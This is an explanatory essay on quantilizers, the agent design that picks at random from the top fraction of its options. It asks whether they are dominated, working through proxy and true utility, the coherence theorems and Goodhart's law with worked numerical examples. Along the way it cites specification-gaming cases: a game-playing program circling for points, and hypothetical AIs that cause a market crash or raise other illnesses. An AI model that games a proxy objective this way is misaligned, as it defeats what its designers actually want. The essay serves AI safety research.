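# Are Quantilizers Dominated? Proxy Utility, True Utility and Sets of Candidate Utilities

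## Quantilizers, proxies and the senses of "dominated"

A quantilizer is a design for a software agent that ranks its possible actions by a score, keeps the best fraction of them, say the top 10 per cent, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a 2015 paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A maximizer is the standard idealized agent of decision theory. It has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

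Taylor wanted an agent that tolerates errors in its utility function. Her abstract, reproduced in full in MIRI's November 2015 announcement *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with the same task would be less likely to choose such an extreme plan.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top slice of its options. Whether the top option dominates this random pick depends on which utility function does the ranking and on what "dominated" means, which people who use the word often leave unsaid. The objection to quantilizers is that it does, because an agent that can rank its options knows which one comes first and has no reason to settle for the third.

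### Proxy utility and true utility

The proxy utility, U, is the function that someone has written down or a system has learned, and the agent uses it to rank its options. The true utility, V, scores the same options by what the designers care about. Designers use U because they don't have V. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists two practical sources of U: human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent, and objectives that engineers write by hand. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) adds the everyday case of a person typing a request to an AI system, where the prompt is the proxy and the person's intent, including unstated requirements, is the true objective.

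The two functions can diverge unexpectedly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some well-known cases. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost instead of completing the race. Simulated walkers evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. MIRI's announcement gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness.

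The shortfall of an action is U minus V, or how much the proxy overrates it. A large shortfall does not by itself mislead a maximizer. If U equals V plus 5 for every action, then every shortfall is 5, but both functions rank the actions in the same order, so the action that maximizes U also maximizes V. A maximizer is misled when shortfalls differ between actions by enough to change which action ranks first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise states that maximizing the proxy can go wrong if an output with low true reward has a higher proxy reward than the output that is truly best.

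One might hope that a U which correlates strongly with V would be good enough. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why it may not be. Optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they want, and an agent that searches hard enough can leave the range in which the correlation held. This is a form of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure for control. (Demski and Garrabrant use the letters the other way round, with V for the proxy and U for the function that people want.)

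*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls true reward, here V, "an idealization." Designers may disagree with one another or have no settled view about situations they have never met. An analyst can therefore replace V with a candidate set, which contains every utility function that might be the true one, with no probabilities attached. Carey does this by writing true performance as the sum of the explicit reward, U, and an implicit reward, which is whatever the designer left out. The implicit reward is the shortfall with its sign reversed. Carey assumes only that it belongs to a specified family of functions and is not too low, on average, for the actions that humans demonstrate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea by training a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of one.

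### How a quantilizer chooses

Besides the ranking by U, a quantilizer needs a fraction q and a base distribution D, which is a probability distribution over actions that people trust on average. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Nobody knows how to write such a distribution explicitly, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a generative model, such as a language model, on human actions and sampling from it.

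"On average" matters in this definition. Demski and Garrabrant compare D to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple without inspecting any of them. Someone who selects hard for a feature that the rotten apple has in abundance loses that protection. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its average error, and they leave both questions open.

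A q-quantilizer samples from the base distribution D restricted to its top fraction q as ranked by U. In Carey's formal definition, every action above a threshold score gets probability D(a)/q, every action below it gets zero, and the action at the threshold gets whatever probability remains. Dividing by q scales up the surviving probabilities so that they sum to 1. A quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution is, and Taylor's worst-case guarantee depends on this bound.

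A quantilizer needs a rule for actions that tie at the threshold. Carey puts them in an arbitrary order, whereas *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to D. The choice of rule can affect how well the quantilizer does on the true utility V but not on the proxy U, because tied actions have the same U score but may have very different V scores.

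At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution D unchanged. As q approaches 0, it approaches choosing the action with the highest U among those to which D gives some probability. A maximizer considers every action, but a quantilizer never takes one that D rules out, however high its U. When D describes human behaviour and q is between these extremes, MIRI calls the result a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. MIRI also presents quantilizing as a precise version of satisficing, the older idea of looking for an option that is good enough.

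### An example with ten actions

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, a1 to a10. Each action ai has a base probability of 0.1 and a proxy utility of U(ai) = i. The top 30 per cent of the base distribution, ranked by U, consists of a8, a9 and a10. The 0.3-quantilizer therefore takes each of these with probability 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, and its expected U is (8 + 9 + 10)/3 = 9. The proxy maximizer takes a10 and gets a U of 10.

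| Fraction q | Top slice | Probability of each action in it | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 to a10 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | a6 to a10 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | a8 to a10 | 1/3 | 9 |
| 0.1 or less | a10 | 1 | 10 |

For some values of q, the top q of the base distribution includes only part of an action's probability. With q = 0.25, a9 and a10 get 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 each, a8 gets the remaining 0.2, and expected U is 9.2. Because the set is finite, the quantilizer already behaves as a maximizer at q = 0.1.

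*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes naively building such an agent by sampling from the base distribution several times and returning the highest-scoring sample. This only approximates a quantilizer. Ten independent draws from the ten actions include a10 with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, while the 0.1-quantilizer takes a10 every time.

Expected U rises as q falls, and this pattern is not specific to the numbers in this example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that, similarly, letting a trained policy move further from the base policy never lowers the best proxy reward it can reach. But the last column of the table contains only proxy scores. The example has not yet specified V, so we cannot infer V(a10) from the fact that a10 has the highest U.

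### What "dominated" leaves open

For these ten actions, the charge is that a10 dominates a random draw among a8, a9 and a10. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* describes a more elaborate version as the "standard objection" to agents that randomize. On this version, an agent that sometimes takes actions that are suboptimal by its own utility function has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop. The essay supports the objection with a proposition that a mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal. Both concern one fixed utility function, and the essay then argues that the objection fails for an agent that evaluates its choices by a set of functions.

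Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, say that one option dominates another if it is better "regardless of some specifics". Their theory covers several of the notions of dominance that economists use, and the specifics vary with the context. In a game they may be a player's beliefs about what the others will do, and in a choice between insurance plans they may be the buyer's attitude to risk. We therefore can't check whether quantilizers are dominated until we specify what may vary. For quantilizers, "dominated" has three possible meanings.

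One option **statewise dominates** another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one.

- Option A pays 5 in dry weather and 3 in rain, and option B pays 4 in dry weather and 3 in rain.
- A statewise dominates B, and nobody needs a weather forecast to choose between them.

**Lower in expectation** is a weaker relation. It requires probabilities, and it compares two averages under one named utility function.

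- A coin toss pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the alternative is a sure payment of 6.
- The toss is lower in expectation, 5 against 6, but it pays more on heads, so the sure payment does not statewise dominate it.

An option is **Pareto-dominated across a candidate set** of utility functions if some alternative has at least as high an expected value under every function in the set and a higher one under at least one.

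- Option A scores 4 by candidate V1 and 2 by candidate V2, and option B scores 3 and 2, so A Pareto-dominates B.
- Raise B's score by V2 from 2 to 3, and neither option dominates the other.

A statewise dominated option never has higher expected utility than the option that dominates it, whatever the probabilities of the states. But the coin toss shows that an option can have lower expected utility than another without being statewise dominated by it. If the candidate set contains only one utility function, an option is Pareto-dominated exactly when some alternative has higher expected utility under that function. Each additional candidate adds an inequality that the alternative must satisfy.

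Statewise dominance and Pareto-dominance are formally similar, so they are easy to confuse. Both fit a scheme that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1950. As Manski and Tetenov (2014) summarize it in *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules*, a decision rule is inadmissible, or weakly dominated, if another rule has at least as good an average performance in every possible state and a strictly better one in some state. Wald's states may differ in the loss function as well as in the facts. If the states are candidate utility functions, an inadmissible rule is one that is Pareto-dominated across the candidate set. Manski and Tetenov also show that the results depend on how performance is measured. When they replace the average with a quantile of the welfare that a rule produces, they find that some rules based on hypothesis tests are, under some conditions, best in every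 state. Generically, no rule is best in every state when performance is measured by the average.

The ten actions illustrate how the relations differ. If nothing about the world is uncertain, the quantilizer's own draw is the only chance event, and its three possible results can be treated as states. In those states a10 scores 10, 10 and 10 by U, and the 0.3-quantilizer scores 8, 9 and 10, so a10 statewise dominates the quantilizer by U. If instead U(a10) = 10 is an average over two equally likely states of the world, 20 in one and 0 in the other, while a8 and a9 keep their sure scores, the proxy maximizer still has the higher expected U, 10 against 9. But in the state where a10 scores 0, the quantilizer does better whenever it draws a8 or a9, so a10 no longer statewise dominates it, even without assuming any error in U.

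### Dominated by what?

A claim of dominance also depends on what else the agent could have done. Cheng and Börgers insist that the alternatives should include mixtures. Suppose that option A scores 10 under V1 and 0 under V2, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 4 under both. Among single actions, C is undominated, because A and B are each worse than C under one candidate. But a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 under both candidates, so it Pareto-dominates C.

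A dominated option can become undominated when some of the alternatives are ruled out. MIRI's announcement says that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep expected cost low relative to the base distribution. With q = 0.3, this caps the probability of each of the ten actions at 1/3, and no lottery within the cap has an expected U above 9. Always taking a10 breaks the cap because it raises the probability of a10 from 1/10 to 1. Taylor's optimality result and the claim that quantilizers are dominated are both correct by U, because they compare the quantilizer with different alternatives.

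The post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why, if the most extreme actions are the dangerous ones, an agent should sample at all instead of taking the action at the 99th percentile. In the ten-action example, the nearest equivalent is always taking a9. This policy has a U of 9, the same as the expected U of the 0.3-quantilizer, so the objection that a10 has a higher U than the quantilizer doesn't carry over to a9. Always taking a9 yields V(a9), while the quantilizer yields V(a8), V(a9) or V(a10) depending on which action it samples, and U can't determine which policy is better by V.

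With the blanks filled in, the charge is that the 0.3-quantilizer has a lower expected U than the proxy maximizer, 9 against 10, when every lottery over the ten actions is available. This is true. The example does not yet include the values of V needed to determine whether the same holds for V.

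## Why randomizing loses by the proxy's own measure

The objection to quantilizers is strongest if U is exactly what the agent wants. The designers then made no mistake for the agent to guard against, and it is hard to see why an agent that knows a10 is its best action would ever take a8. A lottery's expected U is an average of its actions' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of those scores.

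To prove this, write M for the highest U among the available actions and p(a) for the probability that a lottery takes action a. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the lottery falls short of M by

M − E[U] = Σ p(a) × (M − U(a)).

No action scores above M, so no term in the sum is negative and the lottery can't beat the best action. The sum is zero only if every term is zero, which requires every action with a positive probability to score M. A lottery is therefore optimal by U exactly when every action it can draw is optimal. The "standard objection" to agents that randomize is based on this proposition. The same reasoning works for infinitely many actions as long as one of them is best. If the scores are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, no action or lottery is best.

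In the running example M is 10, so the 0.3-quantilizer loses (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 unit. The loss rises to 2 units at q = 0.5 and 4.5 at q = 1. The loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a8, a9 and a10 scored 9.98, 9.99 and 10, the 0.3-quantilizer would lose only 0.01. The proof shows that quantilizing loses some expected U, but not that the loss is large.

*In Defense of Randomization*, a paper on Bayesian statistics, treats it as well known that no random decision gives a single agent more expected utility than the best deterministic one. A 2013 seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics says that flipping a coin instead of deciding violates most theories of choice, since they imply that a person prefers the best outcome for sure to any lottery over several outcomes. According to the speakers, their experiments show that such "dominated randomization" can still attract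 people. They also investigate whether people use the coin to avoid responsibility for the decision.

### Ties and other exceptions

The proof has an exception when every action the quantilizer might draw ties for the highest proxy score. If a8, a9 and a10 all scored 10, the 0.3-quantilizer would lose nothing. But if a9 scored 10 and a8 still scored 8, it would lose 2/3 of a unit, because it would still draw a8 a third of the time.

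*Why Be Random?* by Icard illustrates the exception with a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty intersection. Stopping wastes time and fuel, but an unseen patrol officer might fine a driver who doesn't stop. On the usual Bayesian view, the driver may flip a coin only if the two options look equally attractive. Suppose stopping lowers utility by 1 and a fine lowers it by 50. Flipping a coin is then harmless if the chance of an officer is exactly 2 per cent, and at any other chance one of the options is better than the coin. Icard thinks this view is incomplete, because people, animals and artificial agents often behave as if at random. The usual explanation is that they have limited computing resources, but Icard finds it surprisingly difficult to make that explanation both precise and compelling.

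Even the exception for ties depends on scoring a lottery by its average. In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody considers risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The theory scores a lottery by starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk. A sure payment of 1 then scores 1, and so does an even chance of 4 or 0, because 0.5² × 4 = 1. A coin flip between these two options gives 0, 1 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. It scores 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, which is worse than either option.

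The proof also assumes that an action's score doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take it. Suppose two copies of a program must each output 0 or 1 without communicating, and win a prize only if their outputs differ. A deterministic program always loses, because both copies output the same digit. If each copy outputs 1 with probability p, they win with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches one half at p = 0.5.

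Randomizing can also help when another person would otherwise control part of the decision. In an example from *In Defense of Randomization*, a researcher collects a sample and somebody else makes a decision based on it. The decision-maker gets the highest expected utility by requiring a random sample, which stops the researcher from choosing one arbitrarily. Neither situation arises with the ten actions, where a10 scores 10 however often the agent takes it.

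### Actions with uncertain results

So far each action has had a fixed result. The table below returns to the case in which a10 gives 20 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, the two states being equally likely, while a8 and a9 keep their fixed scores. It also includes a lottery that takes a9 with probability 2/3 and a10 with probability 1/3. For the two random choices, the figure in each state is an average over the agent's own draw.

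| Choice | U in the good state | U in the bad state | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| a8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| a9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| a10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 12.33 | 5.67 | 9 |
| a9 (2/3) or a10 (1/3) | 12.67 | 6 | 9.33 |

As before, always taking a10 gives the highest expected U but doesn't statewise dominate the quantilizer, because in the bad state it gets 0 while the quantilizer averages 5.67.

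Changing the probabilities never puts the quantilizer ahead of a maximizer that knows them, because the averaging proof applies to whichever action is best under those probabilities. For example, if the good state has a probability of only 0.4, always taking a10 gives an expected U of 8, and the quantilizer does better with (8 + 9 + 8)/3 = 8.33. But the maximizer then takes a9 instead and gets 9.

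A maximizer with mistaken probabilities can do worse than a quantilizer by U itself, even if U and V are identical. If it believes the states are equally likely when the true probability of the good state is 0.4, it takes a10 and averages 8, while a quantilizer with the same mistaken belief averages 8.33. So the claim that maximizing is best by the proxy's own measure holds only relative to the agent's probabilities.

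The quantilizer is nonetheless statewise dominated in this example, though not by a10. The lottery over a9 and a10 in the last row of the table does 1/3 of a unit better in each state. It is the quantilizer's lottery with the probability of a8 moved to a9, which is better in both states. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026), a paper about steering agents who choose under uncertainty, uses this kind of substitution in a general proof. A randomized policy that gives some probability to a dominated action is itself dominated, because moving that probability to the dominating action never lowers expected utility under any of the utility functions considered and raises it under at least one. The comparison there is across utility functions rather than states, but the substitution works the same way.

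### The coherence argument

A defender of quantilizers might ask why an agent should care about expected U. The usual reply is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will waste things it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, sets out this coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where he calls a strategy dominated if "there exists some other strategy that does strictly better".

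His opening example is a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending up a penny poorer with the same kind of slice.

In another example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She would have had 3 more apples if she had never traded. As long as she values apples at all, we can see that she has done badly without knowing how much she values an orange. The argument is persuasive because we can use it to criticize her choices without saying what she should want.

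U puts a quantilizer's actions in a consistent order, unlike the circular pizza preferences, but the quantilizer doesn't always follow that order. Suppose the agent has already settled on a10, with its sure score of 10, and then chooses again by quantilizing. With probability 2/3 it exchanges a10 for an action it ranks lower and gets nothing in return. If the agent's preferences are U, it has wasted something, just as Alice did.

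That condition is essential because the coherence argument doesn't determine what an agent prefers. Yudkowsky explicitly says that it gives no guidance on which things to value. An observer who sees the 0.3-quantilizer make one choice could describe it as maximizing a different function, W, which gives 1 to each of a8, a9 and a10 and 0 to everything else. The three actions tie under W, so choosing among them at random loses no utility.

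The description fails once the options change. If a10 is removed and the base distribution is spread evenly over the remaining nine actions, the 0.3-quantilizer takes a8 and a9 with probability about 0.37 each and a7 with probability about 0.26. W doesn't fit this choice, because it scores a7 below a8. Any utility function that fits both choices must score a7 and a8 equally, and U doesn't. An observer can therefore find a function that a quantilizer maximizes, but only one that ignores differences the agent uses to rank its actions.

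### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky presents his examples as glimpses of a large family of "coherence theorems". He concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is what mathematicians would call a proof, and he names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. People in AI safety had cited this family to show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this. He finds that several of the cited theorems make no reference to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, since they show that a set of bets can guarantee a loss for anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. But Thornley points out that they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

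The best known of the cited theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't involve domination. Independence, the axiom that matters most for randomizing, requires an agent that strictly prefers X to Y to also strictly prefer a lottery containing X to the same lottery with Y in its place. Each of the original ten actions has a certain result, and the agent prefers a10 to a8. It must therefore prefer the quantilizer's lottery with a10 in place of a8, which raises expected U from 9 to 9.67. It also prefers a10 to a9, so it must prefer to replace a9 too, which raises expected U to 10. The verdict against the lottery follows from the ranking of single actions only if Independence holds, so someone who rejects the axiom can reject the verdict.

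Yudkowsky defends Independence with a version of the Allais paradox, a pattern that experimenters have found in people's choices. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of five million to a 50 per cent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an added 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, so the two preferences violate Independence. Someone who has both will pay a penny to switch to the five-million gamble before a coin decides whether the gamble goes ahead. If it does, the same person will pay another penny to switch back to the sure million, and will end up two pennies poorer than if they had never switched.

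Thornley objects that arguments of this type, known as money pumps, depend on substantive assumptions and so aren't theorems. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms with money pumps, but its argument for Independence relies on another of the axioms, Completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample to Completeness is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. A person may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar, so this person instead has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

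An agent with such gaps can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. It can also pick at random between the egg and the album without acting against any preference. But a quantilizer whose preferences are given by U has no such gaps. U assigns every action a number, so any two actions are comparable, and the quantilizer strictly prefers a10 to a8. Thornley's objection weakens the case that advanced agents must have a utility function, but it doesn't affect the averaging proof for agents that do have one.

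The complete class theorem is more directly relevant because it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. As Thornley states it, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. He objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, but preferences defined by U are both.

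Together, the theorem and the averaging proof imply that a quantilizer is undominated across states, as measured by U, only if some positive probabilities for the states make every action in its top slice tie for the highest expected U. In the example with uncertain results, a8 always scores one unit less than a9, so the 0.3-quantilizer fails this test. The lottery over a9 and a10 passes, since those two tie for first when the good state has a probability of 0.45. But an undominated lottery can still have lower expected U than a single action. For example, an agent that gives the good state a probability of 0.5 loses 2/3 of a unit of expected U by choosing this lottery over a10.

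*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, defines dominance state by state and shows that in games with many turns, an undominated strategy may never maximize expected utility, whatever the probabilities. In its counterexample, a player may refuse to play or may pick a whole number, which loses if it matches a hidden number and wins otherwise. Refusing is undominated, because every number loses in one state. But refusing never maximizes expected utility. There are infinitely many possible hidden numbers, so some must have tiny probabilities, and picking one that is unlikely enough is better than refusing, however bad a loss would be. A commenter objected that this definition of dominance is too strict, since it lets a player turn down every good bet merely because losing is possible. The author replied that the complete class theorem uses the same definition and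 does settle games with a single turn, which include a quantilizer's one choice among ten actions.

Even a maximizer of expected utility can be indifferent between two options when one statewise dominates the other, if there are infinitely many states. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, allow each of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on to have probability zero, even though one of them is certain to occur. Suppose one option has utility 0 in every state and another has utility 1/n in state n. The second is better in every state. But the states up to any number N have a total probability of zero, and beyond N the second option's utility is less than 1/N, so its expected utility is below 1/N for every N and must be zero, the same as the first's. Such indifference can't arise when utilities take only finitely many values, as they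 do in the ten-action example.

### The charge in print

The argument against randomizing is older than quantilizers. Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) uses the example of guessing a lock's combination. Random guessing beats trying 0-0-0-0 over and over, but only because the combination stays the same, and a guesser who knows this can do better still by never repeating a guess. With four dials of ten digits each, that takes about 5,000 tries on average, against 10,000 for random guesses that may repeat. The follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, summarizes the view as "noise hath no power". When Yudkowsky reads that randomization has improved an algorithm, he looks for something stupid in the version without it.

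*The Power of Noise* defends randomization against this general view. It argues, among other things, that engineers often need to plan for the worst case, which typically leads to a random choice. There is also a worst-case argument for quantilizers, but it requires uncertainty about the utility function, and the averaging proof does not include that uncertainty.

The claim that quantilizers are dominated is harder to attribute and seems mostly implied. The closest thing to a published version is the "standard objection", which applies to every agent that randomizes, including one that imitates the variety of human behaviour. The source presents this objection in order to refute it, and counts quantilizers among the designs worth saving. Online critics who have called quantilizers a failure or a dead end give other reasons. One is that a quantilizer amounts to a perfect optimizer with a limit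 on the length of its strategy's description. Another is that an agent can come into conflict with people without pushing its goals to the extreme.

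## When the proxy's best action is not best by the true utility

A quantilizer gets less expected U than the proxy maximizer. Whether it also gets less expected V depends on how much U overrates the top action compared with the rest of the slice. The designers don't know V, but suppose for now that they can assign probabilities to what it might be. Each action then has an expected V, and its expected shortfall is its U minus its expected V.

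### The expected-shortfall test

Write S(a) for the expected shortfall of action a, and a* for the action with the highest U. Let U(Q) and S(Q) be the averages of U and S over the quantilizer's draw. The maximizer's expected V is U(a*) − S(a*), and the quantilizer's is U(Q) − S(Q). The quantilizer therefore has the higher expected V exactly when

S(a*) − S(Q) > U(a*) − U(Q).

The right side is the proxy value the quantilizer gives up, which is 1 for the 0.3-quantilizer in the ten-action example. The left side is how much U overrates the top action minus how much it overrates the slice on average. If U overrates every action by the same amount, the error cancels out and never favours the quantilizer.

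Now suppose that V equals U for a1 to a9, but that a10 has a hidden flaw with probability 0.1. a10 is worth 10 without the flaw and −20 with it. Its expected V is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so its expected shortfall is 3. The average expected shortfall over the slice is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. The left side of the test is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, which is more than the right side, 1. The quantilizer does better, with an expected V of (8 + 9 + 7)/3 = 8, against 7 for the maximizer.

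The quantilizer beats the proxy maximizer here, but it still loses to always taking a9, which gives 9. The averaging proof also works for expected V, so no lottery can have a higher expected V than the best single action. However, U ranks a10 above a9, and only someone who knows that a10 is the suspect action has a reason to reverse that order. The table gives the expected V of each choice as the chance of the flaw varies.

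| Chance of the flaw in a10 | Always a10 | 0.3-quantilizer | Always a9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The quantilizer does better than the maximizer when the chance of the flaw is above 5 per cent. Always taking a9 does better than always taking a10 at a lower threshold, about 3.3 per cent.

A quantilizer has higher expected V than a maximizer only if U overrates the top-ranked action more than it overrates the runners-up. Knowing that one of the top actions is dangerous, but not which one, is not enough. Suppose a flaw that lowers V by 3 in expectation is equally likely to be in a8, a9 or a10. Each action then has an expected shortfall of 1, so expected V is 9 for the maximizer and 8 for the quantilizer. Both have a one-in-three chance of taking the flawed action, and spreading the choice over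 three actions only lowers U.

### Errors that leave the maximizer ahead

Sometimes there is no reason to expect the proxy's best action to be worse than another by the true utility. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows U and knows only that V may differ from it. For every way in which V might differ from U, the agent considers the opposite difference equally likely. For example, it thinks U is as likely to overrate a10 by 30 as to underrate it by 30. The possible errors cancel, so every action has an expected shortfall of zero, and the action with the highest U also has the highest expected V. This agent has no reason to do anything but maximize the proxy, even if it is very uncertain about V.

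The maximizer can also outperform the quantilizer when U systematically overrates the actions it ranks highest. Suppose U is V plus an independent random error that averages zero. The top-ranked action usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error is favourable. Its V therefore tends to be lower than its U, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this selection effect "regressional Goodhart" and distinguish it from other ways in which optimizing a metric can go wrong.

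If V and the error both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, the expected V of an action with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = m + k(u − m),

where m is the average of V and k is the variance of V divided by the variance of U. The fraction k is always between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of U thus predicts less than one extra unit of V, but it always predicts some. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

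For the ten actions, take m = 5.5 and k = 0.5, so V and the error vary equally. Then a8, a9 and a10 have expected V of 6.75, 7.25 and 7.75. The maximizer's expected V is 7.75, which is below its proxy value of 10 but above the quantilizer's expected V of 7.25. For the test, U exceeds expected V by 2.25 for a10 and by an average of 1.75 for the slice. The difference of 0.5 is less than the 1 unit of proxy value that the quantilizer gives up.

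This result depends on the errors being equally variable for every action. If the error for a10 has three times the variance of V, k falls to 0.25 for that action and its expected V falls to 6.625. The quantilizer's expected V is now higher, at 6.875. Thomas and Kwa expect something like this in practice, because more complicated or more heavily optimized plans are likely to be harder to evaluate.

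### What breaks the symmetry

People who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe that the proxy U is more likely to err in one direction than the other. In Armstrong's example, a factory's true utility V is the number of nails it makes, and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximizes U will produce vast amounts of metal and hardly any nails. The mirror image of V is 2U − V, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. If U overrates an action by some amount as a measure of V, it underrates the action by the same amount as a measure of 2U − V. Maximizing U would score very highly on 2U − V, but Armstrong points out that nobody considers 2U − V a serious candidate for what the factory's owners want, so the two directions of error are not equally likely.

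He turns this into an assumption: by the true utility, the policy that maximizes U is worse than some default policy. Writing D for the default, the assumption rearranges to

S(a*) − S(D) > U(a*) − U(D).

This assumption is the expected-shortfall test with the default policy in place of the quantilizer. Armstrong discards every candidate for V that violates it. The remaining candidates no longer cancel out, and an agent that maximizes expected V over them will generally not just maximize U. A more powerful agent makes the right side larger, so the assumption rules out more candidates.

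Suppose the default in the ten-action example is the base distribution, and V equals U for a1 to a9. The assumption then requires a10 to be worth less than 5. The quantilizer beats the maximizer whenever a10 is worth less than 8.5, so it does better here by a clear margin.

This argument has two difficulties. One participant in a discussion under *The reverse Goodhart problem* notes that V and 2U − V are equally well defined given U, since each is the mirror image of the other. The reason for excluding the mirror image therefore has to come from knowledge of what people value, not from the mathematics. A commenter on Armstrong's post raises a more practical objection, that an agent which learns one policy is bad learns little about other policies unless the errors have some known structure. The agent may switch to a different policy that scores almost as well on U and is just as bad. In the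 ten-action example it would switch to a9, which is an improvement only because we assumed that U is right about a9.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The shape of the error distribution can make high proxy scores untrustworthy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, and that optimizing the measure can be counterproductive when the tail is long.

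The results most relevant to quantilizers are in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about language models. Developers often train these models to maximize a learned reward, here U, while penalizing them for moving too far from their original behaviour. The paper shows that this penalty may not protect V if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. It also analyses a simpler kind of optimization, sampling at random from all outcomes with U at or above a threshold t. A quantilizer samples this way, and raising t is the same as lowering q.

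They write U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and prove two contrasting results about the expected V of the sample as t rises:

- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, expected V returns to the average of the base distribution.
- If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit.

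The two cases differ in the most likely way to reach a very high total. With normal distributions, a huge error is so improbable that most high totals combine a fairly large error with a fairly high V. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high total is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a moderate amount of each. Almost everything that exceeds the threshold then does so because of its error, and V is no higher than it would have been without selection.

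A simplified example shows how expected V can rise and then fall. Suppose V is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, and 1 per cent of actions, chosen independently of V, have an error of 100, while the rest have none.

- At q = 1, the average V is 4.5.
- At q = 0.1, nine-tenths of the slice consists of error-free actions with V = 9, and the average is 8.55.
- At q = 0.01, every action in the slice has the error, and the average is 4.5 again.

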